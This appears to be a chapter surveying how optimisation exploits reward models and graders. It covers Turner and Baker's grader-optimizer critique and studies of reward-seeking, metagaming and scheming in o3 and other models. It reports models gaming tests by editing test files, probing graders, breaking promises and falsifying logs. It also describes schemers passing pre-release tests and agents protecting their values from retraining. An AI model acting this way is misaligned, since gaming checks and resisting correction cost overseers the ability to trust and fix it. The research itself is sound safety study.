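The uncertainty can also come from the way designers choose an objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted, given the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The training environment has no lava, so she doesn't mention it. A robot that takes her reward function literally treats lava as harmless and drives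 through it.

Let w be the weights of the true reward and w̃ the weights the engineer wrote down. If φ(ξ) describes how much of each terrain a path ξ crosses, the model assumes

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\,E\big[\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

The average is over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in the training environment, and β reflects how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible w. Since no training path crosses lava, weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava explain the engineer's choice equally well. The robot plans for the worst of these possibilities and goes around the lava.

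This also worked in simulations where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It worked less well when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to find weights on the raw readings that matched behaviour based on those labels, and also estimate how uncertain those weights were. Worst-case planning again needs the candidate reward functions to share a zero point, and the choice of that point affects behaviour. If they all give the robot's starting position a value of zero, for example, the robot tends to stay there when it is very uncertain about everything else.

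The method covers only the rewards its designers allow for. If none of these is close to the true reward, planning for the worst of them may not help.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-n that uses only one reward model. Let ε² be that model's mean squared error on the baseline's answers, with all rewards between 0 and 1. They compare each method with a better policy π*, and measure how rare that policy's answers are under the baseline π₀ by

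$$C=E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of π* by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second is the √n growth in typical error that can occur even when the average error is low, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n loses about that much. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, so a thousandfold smaller error guarantees only a hundredfold smaller loss.

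Their method maximizes the average score minus a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the baseline. This is a form of pessimism because the divergence limits how much the average error can grow, so the penalty acts as an allowance for error. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where r̂ is the proxy score, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of the baseline's answers score 0.5, 9.9% score 0.8, and a worthless 0.1% score 1.0. With β = 0.01, λ is 0.702, and the policy gives a worthless answer about 3% of the time. Best-of-10,000 would do so almost every time. Drawing more samples only brings the method closer to these probabilities, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. With the right β, the loss is at most about √C × ε, and no method can guarantee better than that, apart from a constant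 factor.

The table shows the percentage improvement in a small language model's accuracy over its baseline, with each of four reward models.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma | Llama | Armo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| School maths, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Advanced maths, best-of-8,192 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| Advanced maths, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

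Pessimism clearly helped with the smallest reward model, OASST, on school maths, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. Most of the other differences were small compared with the margins of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found but kept n at 8,192. They suspect that the gap is small because these answers are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal for such answers when n is well chosen.

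### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, suggests using disagreement within an ensemble to tell where a learned model is uncertain. But the ensemble is also made of learned models, so its measure of uncertainty can be wrong too. Searching for the option with the highest pessimistic score favours options whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as searching for the highest ordinary score favours options whose value is overestimated.

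Some evidence suggests that disagreement is a good signal. *UNIQ* cites work in which disagreement was low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. However, merely unfamiliar inputs are an easier test than inputs that a search has selected for high scores and low disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that some errors can't show up as disagreement at all. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + u_j, where c is common to all of them and the u_j are independent. Then

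$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges reduces only the second part of the error, and the disagreement between judges doesn't depend on the common error c. If every answer's true value were higher by h and its common error lower by h, all the scores would be the same, even if h differed from answer to answer. We therefore can't distinguish these cases using the scores alone.

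The five surgery models would probably share their error too, because they learned from the same ordinary plans. All five could easily have scored the paperwork plan near 99, and it would then have won under any of these rules.

Pessimism may still make exploitation harder, because every model must overrate an option for it to score too high. Coste's results support this for errors caused by noisy labels and random starting points. But the models in Eisenstein's ensembles shared errors about ordinary features such as lists and length, which a search finds easily.

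A better reply is to base the uncertainty on something other than agreement between models. Huang's method penalises answers that the baseline rarely gives, so a search can't escape the penalty by finding an answer that several models overrate. The method prevented the decline on school maths. But the penalty is another limit on how far the search can move from the baseline. The method's guarantee also requires the reward model's average error on the baseline's answers to be small, and developers can check this only with reliable judgements from outside the reward model.

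Afrin and Shihab tested pessimistic scoring on school maths problems, with five judges scoring 32 answers to each of 120 questions. Picking answers by their mean score got 12 questions right, while picking by the lowest score and penalising disagreement each got 13. This was a weak test, because the search was small and the model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time. They also tried to bound the error the judges shared by checking answers against the correct solutions. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to rule out anything, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and the two learned judges they considered as substitutes tended to disagree with each other.

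### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic agent can also reject the best option. In the surgery table, letting patients use any hospital is worth 88, but the five models' scores for it differ so much that the authority hires surgeons instead and gets 71. With κ between about 0.12 and 0.47, the authority would have chosen the hospital plan, but setting κ that precisely requires knowing the true values. Trabucco and colleagues have the same problem in choosing α. If α is too small, the model may still overrate bad designs, and if it is too large, the search never goes beyond the recorded designs.

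The bound on the loss weakens as good options become rarer. If π* draws its answers from the best 1% of the baseline's outputs, C is 100, and a typical error of 0.01 allows a loss of about 0.1. If only one output in a million is good enough, C is a million and the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. No other method could guarantee much more from the same reward model. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the amount of preference data also applies to every scoring method, so pessimism can prevent a decline but can't make up for missing data.

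Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. An agent that always does this never learns which unfamiliar things are good, so it keeps scoring them low. The researchers expect the agent will need to ask its designers about such cases. One question may be enough when a robot faces a new kind of terrain, but if an agent asks about an unfamiliar hospital plan, its designers may not know the answer either.

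## Whether an agent must search against its own values

Pessimistic scoring, generative priors and limits on divergence all protect a value model from the search that uses it. The AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that developers should instead build agents with no reason to search for errors in their own values.

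### An actor that wants high grades

Turner and Baker describe a system in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader*, which could be a person, a program or a model, scores them. Suppose developers want a huge number of diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce and train the actor to look for plans with the highest grades.

If this training succeeds, the actor is a *grader-optimizer*, an agent whose main aim is a high score from the grader. It cares about diamonds only as a way to get good grades. If a plan that makes no diamonds would confuse the grader into giving a higher grade, the actor prefers that plan. A capable actor therefore deliberately looks for adversarial examples. Turner and Baker suggest how three kinds of grader could fail.

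| How the grader scores a plan | A plan that might fool it |
|---|---|
| People think about the plan for 5,000 years and write down an estimate | One that impairs their thinking, so that they stop early and write down a huge number |
| A program predicts the world in 100 years and counts the diamonds | One that makes diamonds that last only until the count, or that exploits a mistake in the prediction |
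| A learned concept of diamonds responds to the predicted outcome | One that produces objects that trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

Choosing a simpler goal doesn't seem to help. Turner and Baker expect the same trouble with a grader that evaluates plans for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, because a superintelligent actor could still find plans that the grader misjudges. They conclude that the complexity of human values is not the main obstacle.

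This depends on how much the actor can do. If it could only play tic-tac-toe, a program could check every possible game and grade each move correctly. One reader gave another exception, a grader that awards 1 to a single exact way of sitting on a chair chewing gum and 0 to everything else. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner accepts this example and limits the claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, which are the plans people would most want a powerful AI system for.

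Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but Turner and Baker argue that this may not hold when the actor knows how the grader works and designs the plan to fool it. Improving the grader as the actor improves may therefore not be enough to keep it secure. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, though repeated failures to secure classifiers and Go programs give them some support.

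Turner and Baker are also dissatisfied with capping the grade at 1, because many bad plans might get a 1 too. They doubt that anyone can find a baseline and a fraction q for which most of the plans a quantilizer selects would really produce diamonds.

### The two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference between wanting a good evaluation and wanting what is being evaluated with a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care most about doing what she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. They call this boy "evaluation-child". In the other version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and they call him "value-child".

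At first the two behave alike. Then evaluation-child, who chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them, learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher and, without realizing it, would rate a plan slightly higher if it involved time near the teacher. He starts spending time there and works a little less. When he becomes far more intelligent, he studies her judgement for weak points. Perhaps he finds that if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

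Value-child has no reason to use the blackboard trick, because it wouldn't get any work done. He may have other faults, but he isn't looking for mistakes in anyone's judgement.

Turner thinks evaluation-child's goal is different in kind from value-child's, not just a less accurate version of it. He expects that two people obsessed with diamonds, one with pink diamonds and the other with white ones, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, even though their goals differ, but that an agent that wanted high estimates of diamond production would not make them.

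The story assumes that the mother gave value-child exactly the values she intended. It shows that an agent can fail even if its designers succeed in making it want high grades, but not that instilling a love of hard work would be any easier.

### What the critique does not cover

Evaluation-child searches for plans that his own model of his mother overrates, and he never touches her brain. The critique therefore concerns a different problem from *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward, for example by altering a sensor. The same problem could arise if the grader were a mathematical function or an imaginary Albert Einstein. Securing the grader against physical interference would not solve it.

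Turner and Baker also don't object to using a grader in training to give an agent a goal. Suppose developers reward an agent each time it touches a diamond. The reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the action, and the trained agent may end up wanting diamonds without caring about the reward. Turner and Baker's criticism therefore applies to a language model trained with a reward model only if the finished model aims at high scores.

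A person can compare plans without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants to have fun. A grader-optimizer would want to find the plan that *sounds* most fun, and would be satisfied with one that sounded fun but wasn't.

### Why a reflective agent might avoid fooling itself

A third essay by Turner, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, describes an alternative in which values are influences on decisions rather than a formula that the agent maximizes. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small habits of thought, such as planning to get candy when hungry or reaching for it when it is in sight. Removing the habit of salivating at the word "candy" would hardly matter, since the others would still lead the person to candy. No part of the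 mind has to be right about every possible plan, because none of them scores every plan.

An agent with such values can also use them to decide what to think about. Suppose an agent that cares about diamonds could either improve its manufacturing methods or search through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences. It can predict that one of those superintelligences might trick it into approving a plan that produces few diamonds, so it has a reason not to start that search. A grader-optimizer would welcome a plan that tricked its grader, because it aims only for a high rating.

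Turner imagines value-child's first day at school with his new values. When his friends start talking about a video game, he predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in maths class. He wants to work hard, so he makes an excuse and walks away. A reflective agent could similarly avoid thoughts that it expects to lead it astray.

Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, offered a more formal version, which Turner quotes. Let U be the standard an agent cares about and E the imperfect evaluator it uses to estimate U. The agent can use E to score the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever E scores highest". If E accounts for its own weaknesses, it gives this plan a low score, because it predicts that the search would end at an option with a high E and a low U. Turner doubts that people have a hidden ideal standard like U, but agrees that an agent can recognize that its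 own judgement is fallible and act on that.

This protection is limited by how well the agent understands its weaknesses. One reader imagined value-child learning a little neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner concedes that value-child could make this fatal mistake, but points out that he wouldn't be looking for it. Ordinary selection can still favour overestimates because of the optimizer's curse, but Turner expects these errors to be much smaller than those a deliberate search would find.

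One part of an agent might also mislead another. In Turner's example, someone who wants a golden laptop dwells on how buying it would help the economy, so that their concern for other people supports the purchase. Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to resolve such internal conflicts, but gives little evidence for this.

### Slightly wrong values

Several critics of the essays accepted that grader-optimizers have this problem but doubted that Turner's alternative escapes it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that any powerful AI system's plans must come from strong selection, so the danger is that the selection favours something slightly different from what people want. A grader-optimizer might fool its grader, while training might give an agent like value-child the wrong values. For example, the mother might get an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work for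 its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, just as a person can love their mother without loving her in some exactly correct way. But a grader can fail if a search over all plans finds one that it badly overrates. Shah agreed that losing one habit out of thousands would do little harm, but worried that the agent might learn to value the wrong thing. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent, it may learn to value pictures. If it learns to value pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah also argued that an imperfect grader need not fail if it is good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

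Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that Turner's alternative only seems to remove the conflict between actor and grader because it leaves the designer out. An agent's idea of a diamond may differ from its designer's. When the agent finds a new way to make what it considers diamonds, it sees a brilliant invention, while the designer sees it exploiting a loophole. The agent decides which ideas count as deceptive, so it has no reason to avoid this one. After a discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their apparent disagreement to unclear writing. He clarified that a grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is the grade, so an agent that merely uses a grader among other things doesn't qualify.

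Turner answers a similar objection by pointing out that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. This is a fair reply to the claim that any difference in values makes one agent work against another. But the child can have a mocha without depriving the parent of a latte, while an agent powerful enough to decide how most resources are used may not be able to satisfy its values without depriving others. Turner accepts that an agent that valued paperclips and optimized the whole future would kill everyone, but attributes this to its wrong goal, not to the optimizer's curse.

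### Where a short list of plans comes from

People rarely consider more than a few plans at once, as Turner says of planning a shopping trip or an essay. Shah replied that considering only a few plans doesn't by itself protect an agent from strong selection, because a capable agent won't generate those plans at random.

Choosing the best of three plans applies at most 1.6 bits of selection. But if a learned planner suggests only plans as good as the best of a billion random ones, each suggestion already reflects about 30 bits of selection. Whether the three plans are safe then depends mostly on what that earlier selection favoured.

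Turner's own sketch of a planning program shows how selecting among a few options at a time can add up to strong selection. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, keeps one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats. As with repeated quantilizing, the selection multiplies, so ten rounds can make a particular sequence of changes almost ten million times as likely.

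Shah thought this program looked like a grader-optimizer, since its loop seems only to raise an evaluator's output. Turner replied that the plans the program suggests matter as much as how it evaluates them. An animal-welfare campaigner and a businessman think of different plans because they have spent years caring about different things. Similarly, a planner trained to want diamonds would think of ways to make diamonds, while one trained to want high grades would think of ways to study the grader.

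That reasonably explains why the two agents might differ, but it makes safety depend on how training shaped the planner. Shah pointed out that Turner's case for value-child takes that training for granted.

Wei Dai applied his worry about human judgement to Turner's proposal. He argued that people are roughly the kind of agent Turner recommends, yet they still adopt disastrous ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to consider as many new ideas as a society does and encounter as many dangerous ones. Turner replied that many of these cases involve someone trying to manipulate others, but conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than was assumed in the essays.

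Dai also thought that an agent searching as widely as possible would outcompete a more cautious one. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that examines every plan wastes effort defending itself against the worst of them. This argument is persuasive for a literal search of all plans, which no real system could carry out, but less so for moderately wider searches. KataGo, for instance, plays better with more search in nearly all positions, so developers would still have a reason to widen the search.

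### Whether instilling values is easier than building a secure grader

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the discussion, compared what has to go right in each design. A grader-optimizer needs a grader that the actor can't exploit, and training that makes the actor care about the grader's scores. An agent with its own values needs only training that makes it care about diamonds. If making an agent care about a chosen thing is about equally hard in both cases, the grader-optimizer has the extra problem of needing a grader that can't be exploited.

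Shah doubted that the problems are separate, because developers who want to instil a value for real diamonds must notice when the agent has only produced a picture of them. If they can judge its behaviour that accurately, they already have most of what a good grader needs; otherwise, they may instil the wrong value. Turner rejects this in a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calling robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". In Turner's view, rewards can produce a good value even if the rule used to assign them would fail under a strong search.

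A trainer judges only what the agent does during training, which is much easier than judging every plan a superintelligence could invent. But the agent's behaviour in training may fit several values equally well. If every pretty, transparent rock it finds is a diamond, for example, it may value diamonds or just pretty, transparent rocks. Turner's proposal to reward a pretrained model for collecting diamonds describes a plausible way for a good value to form, but not how often training would produce one.

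Foster suggested that developers could look inside the agent during training to see which reasons they were reinforcing. Shah agreed that this would help, and considered it a way to evaluate plans accurately. By the end they agreed that neither design was obviously better, although Foster still found Turner's more promising. Shah slightly preferred grader-optimizers for cases where people don't yet know what they want. If developers are undecided between diamonds and sapphires, a grader can give high scores to plans that help them decide, whereas instilling a value requires them to choose one now.

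### Which errors reflection can correct

Turner's argument is strongest for one kind of error. Let V be a plan's true value, W how good the plan is by the agent's own values, and Ŵ the agent's estimate of W. The amount by which the agent overrates the plan, from the designers' point of view, is then

$$\hat W - V = (\hat W - W) + (W - V)$$

An agent that wants to do well by its own values has a reason to reduce Ŵ − W, because that error makes it fail by its own standard. It has no such reason to reduce W − V, the gap between its values and the designers'.

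Two agents could overrate the paperwork plan in the surgery example for different reasons.

| What the agent cares about | Its estimate Ŵ | Value by its own standard W | True value V | Error that reflection could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients, with the list as a guide | 99 | 4 | 4 | 95 |
| A short waiting list | 99 | 99 | 4 | 0 |

The agent that cares about patients can notice that people have left the list without treatment and reject the plan. It also has a reason to distrust any search that relies heavily on the list's length. The other agent could reflect for years and still approve the plan, because the plan does empty the list.

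Turner and Baker therefore remove one route from a small error to disaster. An agent need not search for plans that exploit flaws in its own judgement, and an evaluator that is wrong about some strange plans may do no harm if the agent has good reason to avoid them. This weakens any argument that a capable agent will find the worst errors in its value model simply because the model has errors.

An agent with flawed values can still go wrong without any deception. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the agent that stayed in the preparatory state forever was doing exactly what its values favoured. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes doesn't require deception either, but it applies only to full optimization, so an agent with Turner's looser kind of values might stop well short of the worst outcome. How far short would depend on how strongly it pursued those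 values and whether anything else it cared about held it back.

Reflection could even make wrong values harder to correct. Turner and Baker expect value-child to protect his values as he grows more intelligent, because he can see that he would work less hard if he lost them. An agent that valued quartz would have the same reason to protect that value, including from developers who wanted to retrain the agent.

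## Whether trained models aim at what is graded

We can't tell from good behaviour in training whether a language model has become the kind of agent Turner and Baker warn against. A model that aims at what its developers want acts the same as one that aims at a good grade whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

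### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preference as a fact. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preference, so a model couldn't just copy what it had read. Stating the preference in a prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize the statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

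Most of the preferences were trivial. In the programming language Python, for example, text can go in single or double quotation marks with no effect on the program. One copy of a model learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. Another copy learned the reverse.

The second authority is there because models tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. In a trial with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

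The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap}=R_f(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R_f(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

R_f is how often the model's programs have feature f, which in this example is the use of single quotation marks. G_f means the grader wants f, and D_¬f means the other authority wants the opposite. If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority's preference more often than the grader's. When averaging over many tests, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a feature already in 98% of programs can gain only two percentage points.

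They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. The gap changed little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

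Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
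| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It had apparently been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing, and it mostly kept its word once it believed otherwise. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, also found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

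### How much the gap can tell us

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority every time on short Python tasks, but on the other three tests, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the result still makes the size of any single gap less reliable than a change between versions of the same model. One set of documents may also be more believable than another, which would distort the gaps but not the changes.

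A better check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. For one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

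A model can show a large gap without being a grader-optimizer, a model whose main aim is the grade. It might want approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that developers don't change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and the two look the same while a grader is present. The gap also compares only the authorities in the documents, so something the researchers didn't include might influence the model more than the grader does.

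The documents told the models what the grader wanted, and a model could use this information without looking for a plan that the grader would misjudge. Turner and Baker worry most about models looking for such plans.

It is also unclear how well the result generalizes to released models. It comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers add before release. The original versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 were both public, but their gaps of 33 and 2 points differ too much to support a general estimate. Kimi may also respond less to documents that describe OpenAI's grader and leadership.

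Readers raised further doubts in the discussion of the study's forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. One said that OpenAI's leadership would be unlikely to want a strict company policy on quotation marks, which may have weakened the leadership's influence in the comparison. The same reader noted that the study measured only behaviour and didn't look for a representation of the grader inside the models. Another asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training documents. One of the researchers replied that more capable models may recognise false documents. A small gap in a future model could then mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't believe the documents.

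### Models that reason about their graders

Models sometimes write about their graders unprompted. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied this in the same o3 training run. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during capabilities training, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in at least one test the length stayed about the same.

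The next table compares the last of these checkpoints with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

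Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model began to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing about oversight. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

Metagaming is a broad category, and some of it is harmless. Anyone who gets an ambiguous exam question may wonder what the examiner meant, and a model that does the same may only be trying to understand its task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming causes no harm in itself, and they found that successful reward hacking was very rare in training throughout this period.

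*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* removes most of the ambiguity. The user asks for one kind of number, such as an even one, while a stray line in the prompt hints that an odd number earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so when the line mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not a "cost" or "loss". It even worked out a hint written in a programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in. Telling the model clearly that the developers didn't want this, or warning it that people would review its reasoning, reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The model sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

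One commenter on the experiment thought reward was the model's final aim, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to expose itself for such a small gain. One of the experimenters replied that the model had never been trained to look well behaved and could reasonably expect no serious consequences if developers caught it. On the experimenter's view, nobody can currently tell whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal.

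Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its Claude models, and Højmark and colleagues summarize the results from its system cards (the reports that accompany new models). A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning about grading increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

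In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues caution that these results concern awareness of graders, not reward-seeking. Passages from the Fable 5 card, quoted in the forum discussion, support this. Most of the awareness appeared to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, although in some cases the model seemed to act on purpose to satisfy the grader. Suppressing the awareness mainly reduced superficial habits of style and presentation, and its representations were less active in ordinary use than in training.

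Some models do search for weaknesses in their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints looked for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of attempts at tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. This is the closest evidence so far for Turner and Baker's actor, but it comes from settings that strongly resemble graded exercises.

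### Why training might produce such motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat training as a selection process. A model contains many patterns of computation that influence its actions, and a pattern gains influence when the actions it promotes earn reward. To predict which motives will survive, they ask how much each would contribute to its own selection.

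Suppose a coding agent trains on 100 tasks, five of which have faulty tests that reject correct code. An agent that wants to write correct code passes 95, while one that wants to pass the tests can pass all 100, so training favours the second. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward, and the developers intended none of them.

| What the agent wants | Why it scores well in training | What it might do later |
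|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something close to it | It does whatever it expects the grader to reward | Keep acting as though someone may be grading |
| A long-term goal that it can pursue only if developers release it | It earns reward to keep its influence | Seek power for that goal |
| A mixture of narrower aims | Each aim suits some of the tasks | Depends on the aims |

An agent of the first kind searches for the grader's errors because its goal is a high grade. An agent of the second kind, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, may do the same as long as the grade is useful to it. An agent of the third kind may exploit only those errors that its training happened to reinforce.

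Selection alone doesn't determine which kind of motive a model develops. A general motive, such as wanting reward, helps on unfamiliar tasks where narrow habits fail, so varied training should favour it. Narrow habits need less reasoning, which should favour them when tasks are repetitive. Schemers could have almost any long-term goal, so there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers. The intended motives have an advantage too, because developers repeatedly describe them to the model. They can also survive if they score slightly below the maximum, because real training is never thorough enough to eliminate every such motive.

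The order of events in training can also matter. If an AI tries a trick early on and loses reward for it, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. This fits Turner's view that reward builds up values step by step. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model would predict little if such accidents mostly determine the outcome.

Developers also test models before release and discard or retrain those that misbehave. For example, they can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motive, whereas a schemer might refuse in order to be released. Such testing therefore removes reward-seeking but may leave scheming, which is harder to detect and more dangerous.

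### Whether errors in long reasoning are consistent

Even an agent with the wrong aim does limited damage if it can't hold to that aim for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on every attempt. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

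Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. In this example, the right answer is 10.

| Answers on repeated attempts | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
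| 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, though about as accurate. Even so, long reasoning may be a result of inconsistency rather than its cause, because a model probably keeps going for longer once it has gone wrong.

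The effect of model size varied. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions and more varied errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

The study drew strong criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a share doesn't measure the amount of error. The model in the last row of the table is almost always nearly right, yet it counts as completely incoherent, and so might a system far more capable than any person. Someone replying for the study's authors agreed that the term "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the study's conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure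 lumps together failures that have different causes and remedies.

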